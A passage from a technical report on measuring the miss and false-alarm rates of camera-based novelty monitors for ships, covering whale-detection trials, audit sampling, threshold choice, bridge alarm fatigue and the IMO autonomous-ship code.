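Later work extended the method to warmer water and smaller ships. Zitterbart, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling the Laws of Thermal Imaging–Based Whale Detection*, found that thermal systems can detect whales up to several kilometres away in polar, temperate and subtropical seas, and that they detect more whales than human observers do. In *ETAW*, a field study that included double-blind comparisons, humpback whales still stood out from water at 26 °C. Glare and rough seas increased false alerts.

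In 2017, Smith, Zitterbart and colleagues tested the same type of camera off Atlantic Canada, as reported in *A field comparison of marine mammal detections via visual, acoustic, and infrared*. They mounted it only 7.8 metres above the water on a 38-metre vessel, which often rolled further than the camera's stabilizer could correct. The system detected 28% of the encounters that human observers logged, compared with 92% on the *Polarstern*. Of its 9,189 automatic detections, 84.5% were false, mostly birds and waves. That is roughly 13 to 19 false detections an hour, depending on how many night hours the count includes.

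The human observers' counts also showed when the system was failing. In a gentle breeze (force 3 on the Beaufort wind scale), the system made 8.7 correct detections an hour and the observers made 2.3. At force 5 and above, the system's rate fell to 0.2 an hour, while the observers' rate fell only to 1.8. Someone with only the system's log might have concluded that there were fewer whales in windy weather.

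Kirsch, Weber and Adams (2025) report in *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) for North Atlantic Right Whale Detection* that automated thermal detection still has a high false-positive rate. They put its range at 3 to 6 kilometres in ideal conditions and 1 kilometre or less in difficult ones. They found no documented case of a vessel using an onboard detection to avoid a whale, and most trials used stationary or slow vessels. Baille and Zitterbart (2022) conclude in *Effectiveness of surface-based detection methods for vessel strike mitigation* that reliable detection ranges are still too short for the largest container ships, which are fast and turn slowly.

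Few whale researchers have measured the miss rate that would matter most to a ship, which is the chance that a whale enters the protected zone undetected. *A call to standardize metrics for monitoring baleen whales near marine construction* (Szesciorka, Severy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of whale detection. Only one calculated this chance, and only 10% calculated precision or recall.

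### Objects that are hard for both observers

Equal detectability is the assumption most likely to fail at sea. In *Infrared Detectability of Whale Species and Behaviors to Enhance Automatic Detection*, Howes (2026) found that whales' appearance in thermal images varies with species and behavior, and floating debris varies far more than whales do.

Unequal detectability does no harm if the two observers find different objects difficult. The trouble comes when they find the same ones difficult. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the monitor detects object $i$, and $q_i$ the chance that the second observer does. Even if the two work independently, the recall that the evaluator measures on the second observer's list is approximately

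$$\frac{m}{n_1} \approx \frac{\overline{pq}}{\bar q} = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}{\bar q}$$

where a bar means the average over all objects. The true recall is $\bar p$. The covariance is positive when objects that are hard for one observer tend to be hard for the other, so the measured recall is too high and the miss rate too low.

In an invented example, a ship passes 50 containers and 50 low logs. The monitor detects 90% of the containers and 30% of the logs, while the lookout sees 80% of the containers and 10% of the logs. The table gives the average results.

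| | Passed | Lookout sees | Monitor detects | Both detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 50 | 40 | 45 | 36 |
| Low logs | 50 | 5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| All objects | 100 | 45 | 60 | 37.5 |

The monitor misses 40 of the 100 objects. But the lookout's list is mostly containers, and the monitor detects 37.5 of the 45 objects on it, so its miss rate appears to be 17%. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 72 objects instead of 100. Analysing containers and logs separately would remove the bias, but the estimate for logs would depend on the five logs the lookout saw.

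The Canadian trial contains a real example. During 80 hours, two lookouts at separate posts each recorded 34 encounters with toothed whales, a group that includes dolphins, and 24 encounters were on both lists. One lookout also received the thermal system's alerts. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate from the two lists is about 48 encounters, only four more than the 44 that at least one lookout recorded. But operators listening through underwater microphones located another 28, so there were at least 72.

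Some of those 28 may have been too far away to count as misses by the lookouts. The operators first located animals at an average of 2.6 kilometres, compared with 0.8 kilometres for the lookouts. Treating the lookouts as one observer and the microphones as the other gives an estimated total of about 103, which could be too high if the microphones mostly picked up distant animals that the lookouts could not have seen. The estimates of 48 and 103 come from the same 80 hours, so the choice of second observer can matter more than the sampling error.

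Oedekoven and Thomas tried to correct for this problem. They first calculated that the lookouts had detected 35% of the large baleen whales that either team saw pass within 200 yards (183 metres) of the ship, counting only detections made before the whales came that close. They then fitted a model in which the chance of detection depends on distance and on how often whales surface, which allowed for whales that neither team saw. This lowered the estimated recall from 35% to 20% for the lookouts and from 74% to 51% for the civilian observers.

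The correction depends on surfacing patterns taken from the literature and assumes that whales do not swim horizontally while in view. For debris, somebody would have to measure how often a low log shows above the waves. The navy design uses the right definition of a miss, because a sighting counts only if it happens before the whale comes within a set distance. The lookouts missed 80% of large baleen whales when that distance was 200 yards and 91% when it was 1,000 yards.

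### Second observers for low debris

Thermal cameras are likely to be much worse second observers for debris than for whales, because a whale's blow is a tall, warm plume against cold water, while a waterlogged log lies almost flat and is nearly the same temperature as the sea. The alternatives each respond to something different, but they share several weaknesses with an ordinary camera.

| Second observer | What it responds to | Debris it is likely to miss | Weaknesses shared with an ordinary camera |
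|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflected radio waves | Wet wood, and low objects among echoes from waves | Rough seas |
| Lidar | Reflected laser pulses | Distant objects and those awash | Rough seas, fog, spray |
| Thermal camera | Differences in heat | Objects as warm as the water | Rough seas, fog, rain, some glare |
| Human lookout | Visible light | Small or distant objects, and most objects at night | Rough seas, fog, rain, glare, darkness |

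Kirsch and colleagues rate the maturity of these technologies for helping a single vessel avoid whales, on a scale from 1 to 9. Thermal cameras get 6, radar 3 and lidar 2. A steel container may well reflect radar better than a whale does, and darkness and glare do not affect radar, so it is probably the most useful addition for detecting containers. But it may be unreliable for estimating how many logs the monitor misses.

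Sensors mounted beside the camera also view the water at a shallow angle, so the same wave crest can hide a log from all of them. A second sensor would be more useful if it viewed the water from above or from close by. For example, a camera on the ship's side could point down at the water next to the hull. A log that was nearly invisible at 173 metres should be fairly easy to see at ten, and an evaluator could then trace it back through the forward camera's footage to check whether the monitor raised an alarm in time. This would work only for objects that pass close to the hull, but those are the ones the ship came nearest to hitting. The side camera would need its own light at night.

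A second observer that detects only a random fifth of objects still gives an unbiased estimate of the monitor's recall. A sharper observer gives a biased estimate if it misses the same floating logs as the monitor. However, a weaker observer needs more time to detect enough objects. The hypothetical ship would have 59 natural encounters in about 12 years, but a second observer that detects half of them would need about 24 years to reach 59.

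### Reviewing a sample of unflagged footage

In an audit, people review some of the ship's stored clips in which the monitor raised no alarm, so no second sensor is needed. If they choose the clips at random, the share that contain missed objects is an unbiased estimate of the share in all the unflagged footage.

Random review is inefficient because nearly every clip shows ordinary water. A million one-minute clips cover about 16,700 hours, in which the hypothetical ship would have about 17 encounters. If each encounter falls within a single clip, a random sample of 2,000 clips has a 3% chance of including any of them. The reviewers would almost certainly find no misses, even if the monitor had missed every encounter.

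Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on suspicious clips. These might include clips with scores just below the threshold, radar contacts that the camera software did not report, or sudden changes of course by the officer on watch. To keep the estimate fair, the auditor must know each clip's chance of selection and weight every miss by the inverse of that chance:

$$\hat M = \sum_{i \in \text{misses found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

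Here $\pi_i$ is the chance that the audit selected clip $i$. Where reviewers watched one clip in ten on average, each miss they found counts as ten, to account for the clips they did not watch.

Suppose a ship on a route with much more debris has a million unflagged clips, and the auditor marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers watch 1,000 of the suspicious clips, chosen at random, and 2,000 of the other 990,000.

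| Clips | Total | Reviewed | Misses found | Weight of each miss | Estimated misses | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 50 | About 16 to 116 |
| Others | 990,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 495 | 0 | Up to nearly 1,500 |

The estimated total is 50 misses, but the bottom row could contain many more. Even with none found in 2,000 clips, the rule of three allows a rate of up to about 0.15%, which would be nearly 1,500 misses in 990,000 clips. If the monitor raised timely alarms in 150 other encounters, its estimated miss rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Another 1,500 misses among the ordinary-looking clips would raise that to about 91%.

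The estimate is also unstable. A single miss among the 2,000 ordinary-looking clips would add 495 to the total, raising it from 50 to 545. Reviewing more suspicious clips would not reduce this instability. To get the upper limit on misses among ordinary-looking clips below 50, reviewers would have to watch nearly 60,000 of those clips without finding a miss. At ten times normal speed, each clip takes six seconds to watch, so the review would take about 100 hours. This is feasible for a fleet operator, but reviewers could easily overlook a small, distant log at that speed.

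Every clip must have some chance of selection, including the ordinary-looking ones, which produce few finds. If the audit skipped those, it would provide no information about objects that left no trace in the score, on the radar or in the ship's movements, and these may be the monitor's worst misses.

An encounter that spans several clips can distort the count. If a log stays in view for three one-minute clips and reviewers watch one clip in ten at random, they have a 27% chance of watching at least one of them. Giving such encounters a weight of 10 would therefore count each one almost three times on average. One solution is to assign each encounter to a single clip, such as the one in which the ship draws level with the object, and count it only if the sample includes that clip. The reviewer also watches the preceding minutes, because the monitor may have raised a timely alarm before the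 clip began.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In the Canadian whale trial, a first review accepted 1,501 of the automatic detections as real. Three people then rechecked these and rejected 74, about 5%. They did not recheck the 7,688 that the first review rejected, so any real whales among those remained in the count of false alarms. An audit of a novelty monitor should send a random sample of both accepted and rejected clips to a second reviewer.

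Auditors can measure how often reviewers overlook objects by secretly mixing in footage from staged trials. If the reviewers find 40 of 50 staged objects, their recall is 80%, and the estimate of 50 misses rises to about 63. This correction is too small if the staged objects are easier to see than the real ones. In the bottom row of the table, where reviewers found no misses, the estimate stays at zero, but the upper limit rises from nearly 1,500 to more than 1,800.

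### Software as the first reviewer

A vision-language model could screen all million clips and mark likely misses for human review. Suppose it marks 4,000 clips, and reviewers find 15 misses in a random 1,000 of them, which implies about 60 among all 4,000. They also check 2,000 of the 996,000 unmarked clips and find none. The upper limit on misses among the unmarked clips is again nearly 1,500. The model makes it easier to find examples that help developers improve the monitor, but it hardly lowers the audit's upper limit on misses, which still depends on how many unmarked clips people check.

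Auditors can also use the model's scores instead of a simple division into marked and unmarked clips. Let $f_i$ be the model's estimate of the chance that clip $i$ contains a miss, and let $y_i$ be 1 if a person finds one there and 0 otherwise. The estimated total is

$$\hat M = \sum_{\text{all clips}} f_i + \sum_{\text{reviewed clips}} \frac{y_i - f_i}{\pi_i}$$

The first sum is the model's own estimate, and the second corrects it with the human reviews. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers use the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference. Suppose the chances of a miss that the model assigns to each of the million clips add up to 80. People review a random 10,000 clips and find two misses, while the model's chances for those clips add up to 0.8. The correction is (2 − 0.8) × 100, or 120, so the estimate becomes 200.

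If the model is accurate, the corrections are small and the auditor needs fewer human reviews for the same precision. If it is inaccurate, the estimate is still correct on average but varies more. When misses are this rare, the usual confidence interval can be badly wrong. If the reviewers had found no misses in the 10,000 clips, the estimate would have been zero, and the small differences between $y_i$ and $f_i$ would have made the interval look very narrow, even though there could still be up to about 300 misses by the rule of three.

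A model that reviews the footage is also a second observer, and it may miss the same objects as the monitor. The vision-language models that Christensen and colleagues tried often failed to recognize a diver's flag, and their monitor relies on such a model. If a similar model reviewed the frames in which the monitor raised no alarm, it would probably miss many of the same flags, so the review would not reveal those misses.

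Unlike a live monitor, the reviewing model can use footage recorded after the alarm was due. It can find a floating log in the frames where the ship is closest to it, then trace it back to when the ship still had time to turn. Auditors can test this by running the model on footage of staged objects at several distances, including passes on which the monitor raised no alarm. The model's recall on the passes without an alarm is more useful than its overall recall, because the audit is meant to find objects the monitor missed.

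## Choosing a threshold and an acceptance limit

To set the threshold, the ship's owner has to decide how many false alarms a prevented miss is worth. The owner can assign a weight to each type of error and minimize the weighted total, or decide how many false alarms the crew can accept and choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit.

### Putting a cost on each error

With the threshold at $t$, the expected cost per hour at sea is

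$$C(t) = c_F\,\lambda(t) + c_M\,\varepsilon\,m(t)$$

where $c_F$ is the average cost of a false alarm, $\lambda(t)$ the number of false alarms per hour, $c_M$ the average cost of a miss, $\varepsilon$ the number of encounters per hour and $m(t)$ the miss rate. Most misses do no harm, because the ship passes to one side of the object or somebody on deck sees it. $c_M$ averages over those too, so it is far below the cost of a collision.

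At the best threshold, a small change in either direction saves as much on one kind of error as it adds on the other. If $R = 1 - m$ is the recall per encounter, this happens where

$$\frac{dR}{d\lambda} = \frac{c_F}{c_M\,\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the recall gained for each additional false alarm per hour, which usually shrinks as the threshold comes down. If misses are serious or encounters frequent, the right side is small, so the best threshold is low enough that further false alarms would add hardly any recall.

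Suppose the hypothetical ship spends 5,000 hours a year at sea, and each false alarm costs $2 of an officer's attention. A miss costs $2,000 on average, because one miss in 50 causes $100,000 of damage. The table gives invented error rates for one monitor at seven thresholds, and the resulting yearly cost at three encounter rates.

| False alarms per day at sea | Miss rate | Cost with 0.5 encounters a year | Cost with 5 | Cost with 50 |
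|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 45% | $463 | $4,513 | $45,013 |
| 0.1 | 30% | $342 | $3,042 | $30,042 |
| 0.3 | 18% | $305 | $1,925 | $18,125 |
| 1 | 10% | $517 | $1,417 | $10,417 |
| 3 | 6% | $1,310 | $1,850 | $7,250 |
| 10 | 3% | $4,197 | $4,467 | $7,167 |
| 30 | 2% | $12,520 | $12,700 | $14,500 |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best rate for the usual five encounters a year is one false alarm a day. Going from 0.3 a day to one would add about 365 false alarms for each miss prevented, which is worthwhile. Going from one a day to three would add 417 false alarms a year and prevent 0.2 misses, or about 2,080 false alarms per miss prevented, which is too many.

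The cheapest setting depends heavily on the encounter rate, which the owner may not know to within a factor of ten. It is 0.3 false alarms a day with 0.5 encounters a year, and ten a day with 50 encounters a year. An owner who assumes five encounters a year and accepts one false alarm a day loses about $210 a year if the true number is 0.5, but $3,250 if it is 50. On cost alone, an owner who is unsure should therefore lean towards the lower threshold.

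### Fixing an alarm budget

With an alarm budget, the owner doesn't need to estimate the encounter rate or the harm from a miss. The owner sets a maximum $B$ for the false-alarm rate $\lambda$ and maximizes recall within that limit. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that keeps $\lambda$ at or below $B$. An evaluator can find this threshold from ordinary footage.

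A budget of one false alarm a day allows 41 in 1,000 hours of footage. But to show at 95% confidence that the long-run rate is within the budget, the count must be 30 or fewer, even if false alarms occur independently. The evaluator should set the threshold on some voyages and count false alarms on others, because a threshold tuned on one set of voyages partly fits the glare and birds of those days.

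A false-alarm budget still implies how many false alarms the owner will accept to prevent one miss. On the invented ship, an owner who allows three false alarms a day instead of one implicitly accepts 2,080 more false alarms for each extra miss prevented. A budget also doesn't guarantee any level of recall. If the monitor catches only 20% of encounters within the budget, the owner needs a better monitor, so an acceptance test has to limit both the false-alarm rate and the missed-novelty rate at the same threshold.

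### How many alarms a bridge crew already gets

The monitor would add its alarms to the many that already sound on a ship's bridge. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, counted alarms on the bridges of two sister cruise ships for a study by Lloyd's Register. One voyage of just under 16 hours, in calm seas and good visibility, had 352 alarms, or about 22 an hour. A night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar had 163 in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 61 an hour, though the officers on watch guessed 50 to 70 in total. They were navigating mainly by looking out the windows, while most of the alarms came from the radar and the electronic chart.

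The captain of another large cruise ship counted 2,748 audible navigation alarms in 14 days, about 196 a day, and sent the researchers the total. The captain wrote that the noise sometimes kept the helmsman from hearing orders, and that the team was more likely to miss an important alarm than it should be.

Cruise ships have complicated bridges, so a small cargo ship may have fewer alarms, but the researchers deliberately chose ships with good safety performance. MarineLink's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024) reports Lloyd's Register's finding that hourly bridge alarms in open sea have nearly tripled in about two decades.

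One false alarm a day would add less than 1% to the alarm load on either of these bridges. Six an hour, roughly what the whale detector on the *Polarstern* produced, would add about a quarter to the 22 an hour. Based on the number of alarms alone, a budget of one false alarm a day looks cautious.

Officers have learned to clear alarms without reading them. When Schliemann-Haug and colleagues asked officers about the ten most typical alarms on their bridge, the officers said that about 26% required action and that they read and quickly forgot 32%. During a large fault or a demanding operation, 39% of the officers always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read them. A novelty monitor with a precision of about 2% would give officers even less reason to check its alarms.

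Industrial benchmarks don't help set the budget. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* describes a recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour, which fewer than half the ships in the Lloyd's Register study met. That limit covers every alarm an operator hears, and a novelty monitor that used all of it would raise 720 alarms a day.

Schliemann-Haug and colleagues argue that every false alarm makes a crew less ready to believe the next one. They base this on what officers told them and what they saw on board, but they did not measure how response changes with the false-alarm rate. If the effect is large enough, it can reverse the benefit of a lower threshold. With recall $R$ and officers acting in time on a fraction $a$ of correct alarms, the ship's protection is $R \times a$. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall at one false alarm a day and officers act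 in time on 95% of its correct alarms. The protection is 86%. If a lower threshold raises recall to 94% but brings three false alarms a day, and officers then act in time on only 85% of correct alarms, protection falls to 80%.

An owner can measure $a$ in the blind staged passes described earlier by recording both when the monitor raises the alarm and when the officer acts.

### Alarms that slow or stop the ship

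On a crewed ship, an officer uses the alarm to decide where to look, so a false alarm takes a few seconds of the officer's time. Tsipursky, in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, points out that Rule 5 of the international collision regulations still requires a proper lookout by sight and hearing, whatever the screen shows.

A false alarm costs far more if it makes the autonomy system stop the ship. Suppose each false stop costs $200 in time and fuel, leaving out the danger from ships behind. One false alarm a day, the best setting when the monitor only informs an officer, then brings the total to about $42,700 a year. That is more than four times the $10,000 that the five encounters a year would cost with no monitor. Of the settings in the table, the cheapest is 0.03 false alarms a day, or about one per 33 days at sea. It costs $5,750 a year and misses 45% of encounters.

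It makes sense to use two thresholds. A score above the lower one sends the image to a person for review, and only a score above the higher one stops the ship. When a score falls between them, the ship could slow down while the person looks, which gives them more time and shortens the stopping distance. A supplier should quote separate false-alarm and miss rates for each action, since a monitor that rarely stops the ship by mistake may still send many harmless images, such as pictures of gulls, for review.

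### Human review before the crew is alerted

*Woods Hole and Matson Test Out Real-Time Whale Detection System* (The Maritime Executive, 2024) says that a reviewer checks each probable whale in the WhaleSpotter system within 15 seconds, which ensures that captains "never receive false alerts". *AI-aided thermal infrared detection system prevents whale deaths* (Laser Focus World) reports the developers' claims of essentially zero false positives and a reduction of more than 90% in the risk of striking a whale. Neither article gives data to support "never" or the 90% figure.

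In three months of testing, the system made nearly 1,200 verified detections of whales and dolphins from the container ship *Manulani*. A detection counted as verified if a reviewer accepted it, so the total would include any birds the reviewer mistook for whales. Only an independent second check could reveal such mistakes. In the Canadian whale trial, rechecking overturned about 5% of the detections that a first review had accepted. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,200 would be false. Even if a recheck of all 1,200 found no mistakes, the rule of three would still allow a false-alert rate as high as one in 400. It is plausible that captains rarely receive false alerts, but this trial could not show that they never do.

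Reviewers can also reject a detection of a real whale, in which case the captain is never told. Neither article reports how often this happens. The 90% claim would require the reviewers to be very good, because the software, the reviewer, the captain and the manoeuvre must all succeed. If each of these four steps works 97% of the time, only 89% of strikes are prevented. Kirsch and colleagues found no documented case of a vessel using an onboard detection to avoid a whale.

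Still, review can give both fewer false alarms and higher recall than a stricter threshold. Suppose the owner of the invented ship sets the monitor to ten false alarms a day, with 97% recall, and sends every alarm to a reviewer who passes 2% of the false alarms and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The officer on board then gets 0.2 false alarms a day, and recall is 0.97 × 0.95, or 92%. Without a reviewer, a threshold that gave 0.3 false alarms a day would reduce recall to 82%. The reviewer now causes more misses than the software does, so the owner should test reviewers with staged footage, as in an audit.

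Delay matters much more for debris than for whales. *Manulani*'s system detected animals up to 3.5 nautical miles away, and a ship at 20 knots takes more than ten minutes to cover that distance. The ferry in the earlier example, moving at 10 knots, covers 77 metres during the 15 seconds a reviewer adds. This increases the warning distance it needs from about 75 metres with automatic stopping to about 153, so the container that becomes visible at 80 metres changes from a success to a miss.

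The 15-second figure also depends on a reviewer being free. A fleet of 100 ships, each with ten false alarms a day, would send one every 86 seconds on average. If each takes 15 seconds to review, a lone reviewer would already be busy when about 17% of them arrive, and low sun could trigger alarms on many ships at once. The operator needs spare reviewers and a rule for alarms that nobody reviews in time. The safer rule is to send those alarms straight to the ship.

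### When every layer misses the same object

A miss by the monitor endangers the ship only if nothing else catches the object. The expected number of encounters a year without any warning is

$$N = E \times m \times u$$

where $E$ is the number of encounters a year, $m$ the monitor's miss rate, and $u$ the chance that no other layer catches an object *that the monitor has missed*. Some of these encounters still end harmlessly, because the object is not in the ship's path.

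Multiplying the miss rates of the other layers gives the wrong value of $u$ when the same objects are hard for all of them. In the invented example below, the three layers miss objects independently within each row.

| Objects | Share of encounters | Monitor misses | Radar misses | Lookout misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Low and dark | 10% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |
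| All | 100% | 12.5% | 27% | 36% | 6.75% |

Multiplying the three averages in the bottom row gives 1.2%, or one encounter without warning every 16 years on the hypothetical ship. The true figure is 6.75%, or one every three years. When the monitor misses an object, radar and lookout both miss it too 54% of the time, compared with 10% if their failures were unrelated to the monitor's.

The average miss rate can therefore lead an owner to choose the wrong monitor. If the developers eliminate every miss on easy objects, the monitor's miss rate falls from 12.5% to 8%, but the share of objects that all three layers miss falls only from 6.75% to 6.5%. If they instead reduce misses on low, dark objects from 80% to 60%, the monitor's miss rate falls only to 10.5%, but the share that all three layers miss falls to 5.1%.

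Real layers share such weaknesses, as the earlier comparison of second observers showed for low debris in rough seas. A novelty monitor and an object detector that use the same camera are even less independent, because salt on the lens can obscure the image both rely on.

The formula also converts a risk target into a limit on the miss rate. Suppose the owner accepts one encounter without warning in 20 years, so $N$ is 0.05. With five encounters a year and $u$ at 54%, the monitor can miss at most 1.9% of them. But a monitor that good would miss mostly the hardest objects, which raises $u$. It is safer to set $u$ to 1, which gives a limit of 1%. Demonstrating that limit takes 299 detections in a row. With 50 encounters a year, the limit falls to 0.1% and the test needs about 3,000 detections in a row. No staged trial is likely to be that large, so the owner would do better to slow the ship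 on the worst stretches, or add a sensor that detects low objects, than to set a limit that can't be tested.

### What the IMO code and classification societies require

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, as IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* explains. The adopted text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), says that a navigation system should maintain "adequate" situational awareness, but it sets no numerical limit on missed objects or false alarms.

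Several provisions nevertheless apply to a novelty monitor. An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its operational design domain, and a novelty monitor is one way to do this. The crew or remote operators should get an alert when a critical system leaves that domain or is about to. Where practicable, each situation should produce only one alert, which is a reason to merge flagged frames. Designers should keep the number of alerts low, and operators should have ample time to understand the situation and take control. The risk assessment should rely mainly on independent layers of protection and consider events that could weaken several systems at once, such as an encounter with the low, dark log.

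The code's general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Applicants for approval must agree on evaluation criteria with the government whose flag the ship flies, so numerical limits could be set then, ship by ship. *Assuring Safe Implementation of Decision Support Functionality based on Data-driven Methods* suggests why a general limit is hard to write: systems based on object detection and image classification inherently lack specification. ISO was able to set a limit of one false alarm a day for man-overboard systems partly because a fall from a ship is easy to define.

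Classification societies have been adding their own rules. The Norwegian society DNV combines risk assessment with functional requirements in its class notations for autonomous ships, an approach it calls "deliberately flexible". The French society Bureau Veritas published *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which covers computer vision. Japan's ClassNK revised its guidelines in 2025 to add detailed requirements for autonomous navigation and methods for testing it in simulation, according to Electric & Hybrid Marine World Expo's *Introduction to the ClassNK guidelines for autonomous navigation systems* (2025). A presentation from JSTRA, a Japanese ship-technology association, lists target detection among the subsystems in ClassNK's inspection policy.

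ClassNK has since granted the container ship *Genbu* an autonomous-navigation notation (MarineLink, 2026). The notation shows that ClassNK has approved the ship's navigation system, but it doesn't include a miss rate. An owner who needs a miss rate should ask ClassNK which objects the tests included, how many encounters there were, and how many false alarms occurred over how many hours.

IMO's planned "experience-building phase" may produce better figures. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO's safety committee expected to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan this phase. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Its road map includes a common template for collecting data from ships. If the template includes hours at sea and encounters as well as alarms, regulators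 could calculate both error rates across many ships before they write the mandatory code.

### After an update, a new camera or a new route

Measured error rates apply only to the software version, camera and routes that the evaluator tested. A small shift in the scores can change both rates greatly. In the earlier model with normal distributions and an AUROC of 0.98, a monitor with a threshold of 4.23 standard deviations flagged one ordinary frame a day and 9.2% of novel frames. If an update raises all scores by half a standard deviation and nobody adjusts the threshold, the monitor flags about eight ordinary frames a day, which the crew will soon notice.

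If the update lowers all scores by the same amount, the monitor flags an ordinary frame about once in ten days, and recall falls to 3.4%. This looks like an improvement in the alarm log, so a sudden drop in false alarms deserves as much investigation as a sudden rise.

A monitor's behavior can change even if nobody alters anything on the ship. The monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested sends its images to a vision-language model in the cloud, and a new version of that model could describe the same water in different words. An owner who relies on such a service needs a fixed model version, or at least notice of changes.

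IMO's code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, including updates that may affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability. After changes to hardware, software or operations, operators should also re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations (the document that describes how and where it will work) and repeat the affected parts of the risk assessment. The code does not specify how much testing this requires, and the amount should depend on what changed.

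- After a software update, the evaluator can replay recorded voyages and staged encounters through the old and new versions and examine every case where they disagree. This needs no new time at sea, but the recordings must not have helped to train the update.
- A new camera produces different images, so old recordings cannot show how the monitor will perform with it. Running both cameras side by side for some weeks gives a direct comparison of false alarms, and new staged passes are needed to measure misses.
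- A new route brings different ordinary scenes and a different mix of objects. The evaluator can reweight the old miss rates for each type of object, but has to count false alarms again on the new route.

Old footage can be replayed only if the owner kept it. The code requires logged data to be stored for at least 30 days. In 30 days (720 hours) of continuous sailing, the hypothetical ship would have fewer than one encounter on average, so the minimum is much too short for studying misses.

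Between tests, the owner can check for drift by scoring the same 1,000 stored images every week. Since the images stay the same, a change in their scores means the software has changed. The owner can also compare each day's ordinary scores with those from the acceptance trial, which can reveal a dirty lens or a new season within days. A ship that averages one false alarm a day should have about 30 in 30 days at sea, and a count above 46 or below 14 would be a reason to investigate. Those limits assume that false alarms are independent. If they occur in bursts, the owner should base the limits on the ship's own past months.

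Drift in the miss rate takes far longer to detect than drift in the false-alarm rate. Suppose the owner stages one encounter a month and investigates if the monitor misses four within a year. If the monitor still misses 10% of objects, this rule gives a false warning in about 3% of years. If the miss rate has risen to 40%, the owner has a 77% chance of detecting the change within a year, though it may take the full year. Twelve ships with the same software and cameras could collect 12 encounters in a month.
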